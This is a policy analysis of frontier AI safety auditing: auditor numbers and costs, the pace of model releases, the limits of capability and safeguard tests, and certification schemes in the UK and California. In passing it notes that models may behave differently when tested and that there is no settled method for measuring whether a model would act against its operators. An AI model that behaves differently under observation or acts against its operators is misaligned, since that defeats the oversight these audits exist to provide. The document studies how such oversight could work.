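Companies also found auditors quickly under more recent laws. All 19 platforms in the first year of the EU's Digital Services Act got an audit, and Gujarat's rule on pollution audits created an auditing industry. But much of the work was weak in both cases, so a legal requirement is more likely to create a supply of auditors than to ensure good audits.

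Illinois could learn how many auditors there are from a study like Virginia's, but the study would not give any of them experience. The trade groups' argument is therefore strongest when it is about what the first audits should cover. Those audits could start with questions that auditors already know how to answer.

### How many people can do this work

Britain has the best-known figures for AI assurance, a broad term that covers audits, evaluations and similar checks. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the market at more than 524 companies, about 12,500 workers and £1.01 billion of economic value in 2024. It also counts 161 UK-based assurance firms without reconciling the two numbers, which suggests that people define the field loosely. Independent firms are a fairly small part of the field, and most of the work has little to do with frontier models.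 A firm that tests a bank's lending software for bias may have no staff who can test a biological-weapons filter by attacking it.

The group with those skills is much smaller. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, and developers keep turning to the same ones. METR, for example, has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Rules on independence reduce the supply further. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already consider the existing groups too close to the top companies.

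An audit also needs several kinds of specialist. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks the audit team should match the developer's team role for role, because a team can't audit work that none of its members understand. That is probably too strict for a compliance audit, since a good auditor can establish that a security team skipped a promised test without being able to run it.

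Auditing AI safety plans would require few people. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one difficult question about Anthropic's research. If auditing a whole safety plan took ten times as much work, it would occupy about six people for a year, and auditing all six companies that signed the White House accord would occupy fewer than 40. It is harder to find 40 people with the right skills whom the developers have not already hired.

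There may also be too few clients to support a competitive market. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit, their second level, costs $1 million or more. At $1 million each, six audits would bring in $6 million a year. Five audit firms sharing that equally would each receive $1.2 million, enough to employ four specialists at $300,000 a year each. Firms with other business could still afford to take part, and voluntary deals such as Anthropic's with Accenture involve much more money than the Illinois law is likely to generate. A legislature that wants several independent auditors may have to help pay for them or require more developers to be audited.

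#### Keeping up with new models

METR needed ten or eleven weeks for each of two narrow reviews of Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 the following February, an average of about twelve weeks apart. At that pace, a reviewer who started on the day of a release would have finished shortly before the next model came out.

This is a serious problem for anyone judging whether a particular model is safe enough, since their conclusion may be out of date almost as soon as they reach it. It matters less for a yearly compliance audit, because the record of who approved a release in May, and on what evidence, does not change when the company releases another model in August.

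### What a safety test can establish

It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it does not. If a tester gets a model to break into a secure system once, the model can do it. A failed attempt may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester used the wrong prompts, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early.

If a model succeeds at a task once in every 100 attempts on average, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it succeed. A criminal who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly get a success. Tests of safeguards have the same limitation. A successful attack proves that a filter is weak, but after a week of failed attacks, a different attack might still work.

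Making more attempts solves the statistical problem but does not correct poor technique, which Anthropic found in some of its own tests. Different testers can also get very different results from the same model. OpenAI credited the UK's AI Security Institute, but not its smaller US counterpart, with finding vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6. The two may have looked for different things, but OpenAI would have had a more reassuring picture if it had heard only from the US centre.

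Evaluations also leave out important things. Curi notes that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models, for example by showing how well they code. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

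The science is weakest on whether people could lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might undermine human control. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation and sees a useful role for outside evaluators, but thinks the research does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies' claims about this risk are too general to prove or disprove, so outsiders would do more good by investigating open questions and publishing what they find.

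A company can account for weak tests by treating an unclear result as a bad one, as OpenAI did with Astra's refusals on biology questions. An auditor can check whether a company followed such a rule, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous the model is.

### Questions that can be answered now

An auditor answers many separate questions, and only some of them depend on better tests. The trade groups instead treat the audit as a single task that either has a method or lacks one. The invented company's promise, with its 50% mark on the virology test and its 95% mark for the filters, raises some questions that depend on better tests and some that don't.

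| Question for the auditor | What the auditor needs | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety officer sign the report before the release? | The signed report and the release log | Yes |
| Did the company test the version it released? | Test records and version numbers | Yes |
| Do the filters block 95% of requests in the company's own test? | Access to the filters and engineers who can rerun the test | Yes, with the right staff |
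| Could a skilled attacker get past the filters? | Expert attackers with enough time | Partly: a success is informative, a failure much less so |
| Is a model that scores 45% too weak to help make a biological weapon? | A proven link between test scores and real harm | No, only expert judgement |
| Would the model act against its operators if it had the chance? | A settled method for measuring this | No |

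The first three questions are about compliance, and the last three are mostly about adequacy. Bos's claim that there is no method at all is therefore too strong for the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether the company complied. Accountants could also work from ISAE 3000. NYU Stern similarly calls the audit "relatively modest" and suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Such guidance would address much of the complaint about undefined terms with little effort.

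The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would have to decide whether a company's safeguards were good enough. But companies already make that decision every time they release a model, using the same immature tests. Delaying these audits until the science improves would leave the decision to the company alone. An outside expert could at least report how uncertain the answer is, as long as the law did not require a verdict of pass or fail.

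### Training and accrediting auditors

In July 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology published *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of how AI assurance could become a profession. It draws on interviews with 15 people who worked in assurance, evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should issue certificates.

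Groves and colleagues recommend certificates in separate tracks, so that one person could qualify in a technical specialism and another in governance. This suits frontier AI, where hardly anyone could master the whole job. Their interviewees warned that certification might not make auditors' methods consistent enough to improve the work, and some felt that technical standards can narrow what an auditor examines. The interviewees expected any new profession to be driven mainly by regulation and market demand, which supports the view that there will not be many auditors until somebody has to hire them.

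Two months later, the UK government said it would start by certifying individual auditors, having also considered certifying their methods or accrediting whole firms. Certifying methods can be slow, and auditors may be held to a certified method after better ones appear. The government cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Approval took six months to a year on average, long enough for two or more generations of Claude Opus to come out.

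None of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation that Britain's national accreditation service had approved. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train AI auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The UK government cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

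The government's main step was to plan a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need and the information they need from companies. Certification would come afterwards, so on that timetable nobody could have been certified before late 2026. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. Most of this concerns AI assurance in general, so it could produce many competent auditors of ordinary business software before any who can examine a frontier developer.

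In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). CIO Dive reports that SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

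A register lists auditors for buyers but does not test whether they are competent. The text of AB 1405 before Newsom signed it, in ETO's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, partly addressed this by requiring auditors to document their procedures in enough detail for a third party to assess them. It also required them to follow "widely recognized industry standards", which has the same gap as the Illinois wording. Still, once several auditors have documented their procedures, officials can compare those procedures and build a standard from the best.

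Until certificates are a reliable sign of competence, the surest way to judge auditors is to read their work. Cotra argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which ones are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Secrecy limits how much auditors can publish, as METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic shows. But an auditor can always publish its methods, its team's qualifications and a list of the promises that nobody on the team could assess. If the same promises appear on that list every year, regulators will know which specialists to train and which tests to fund.
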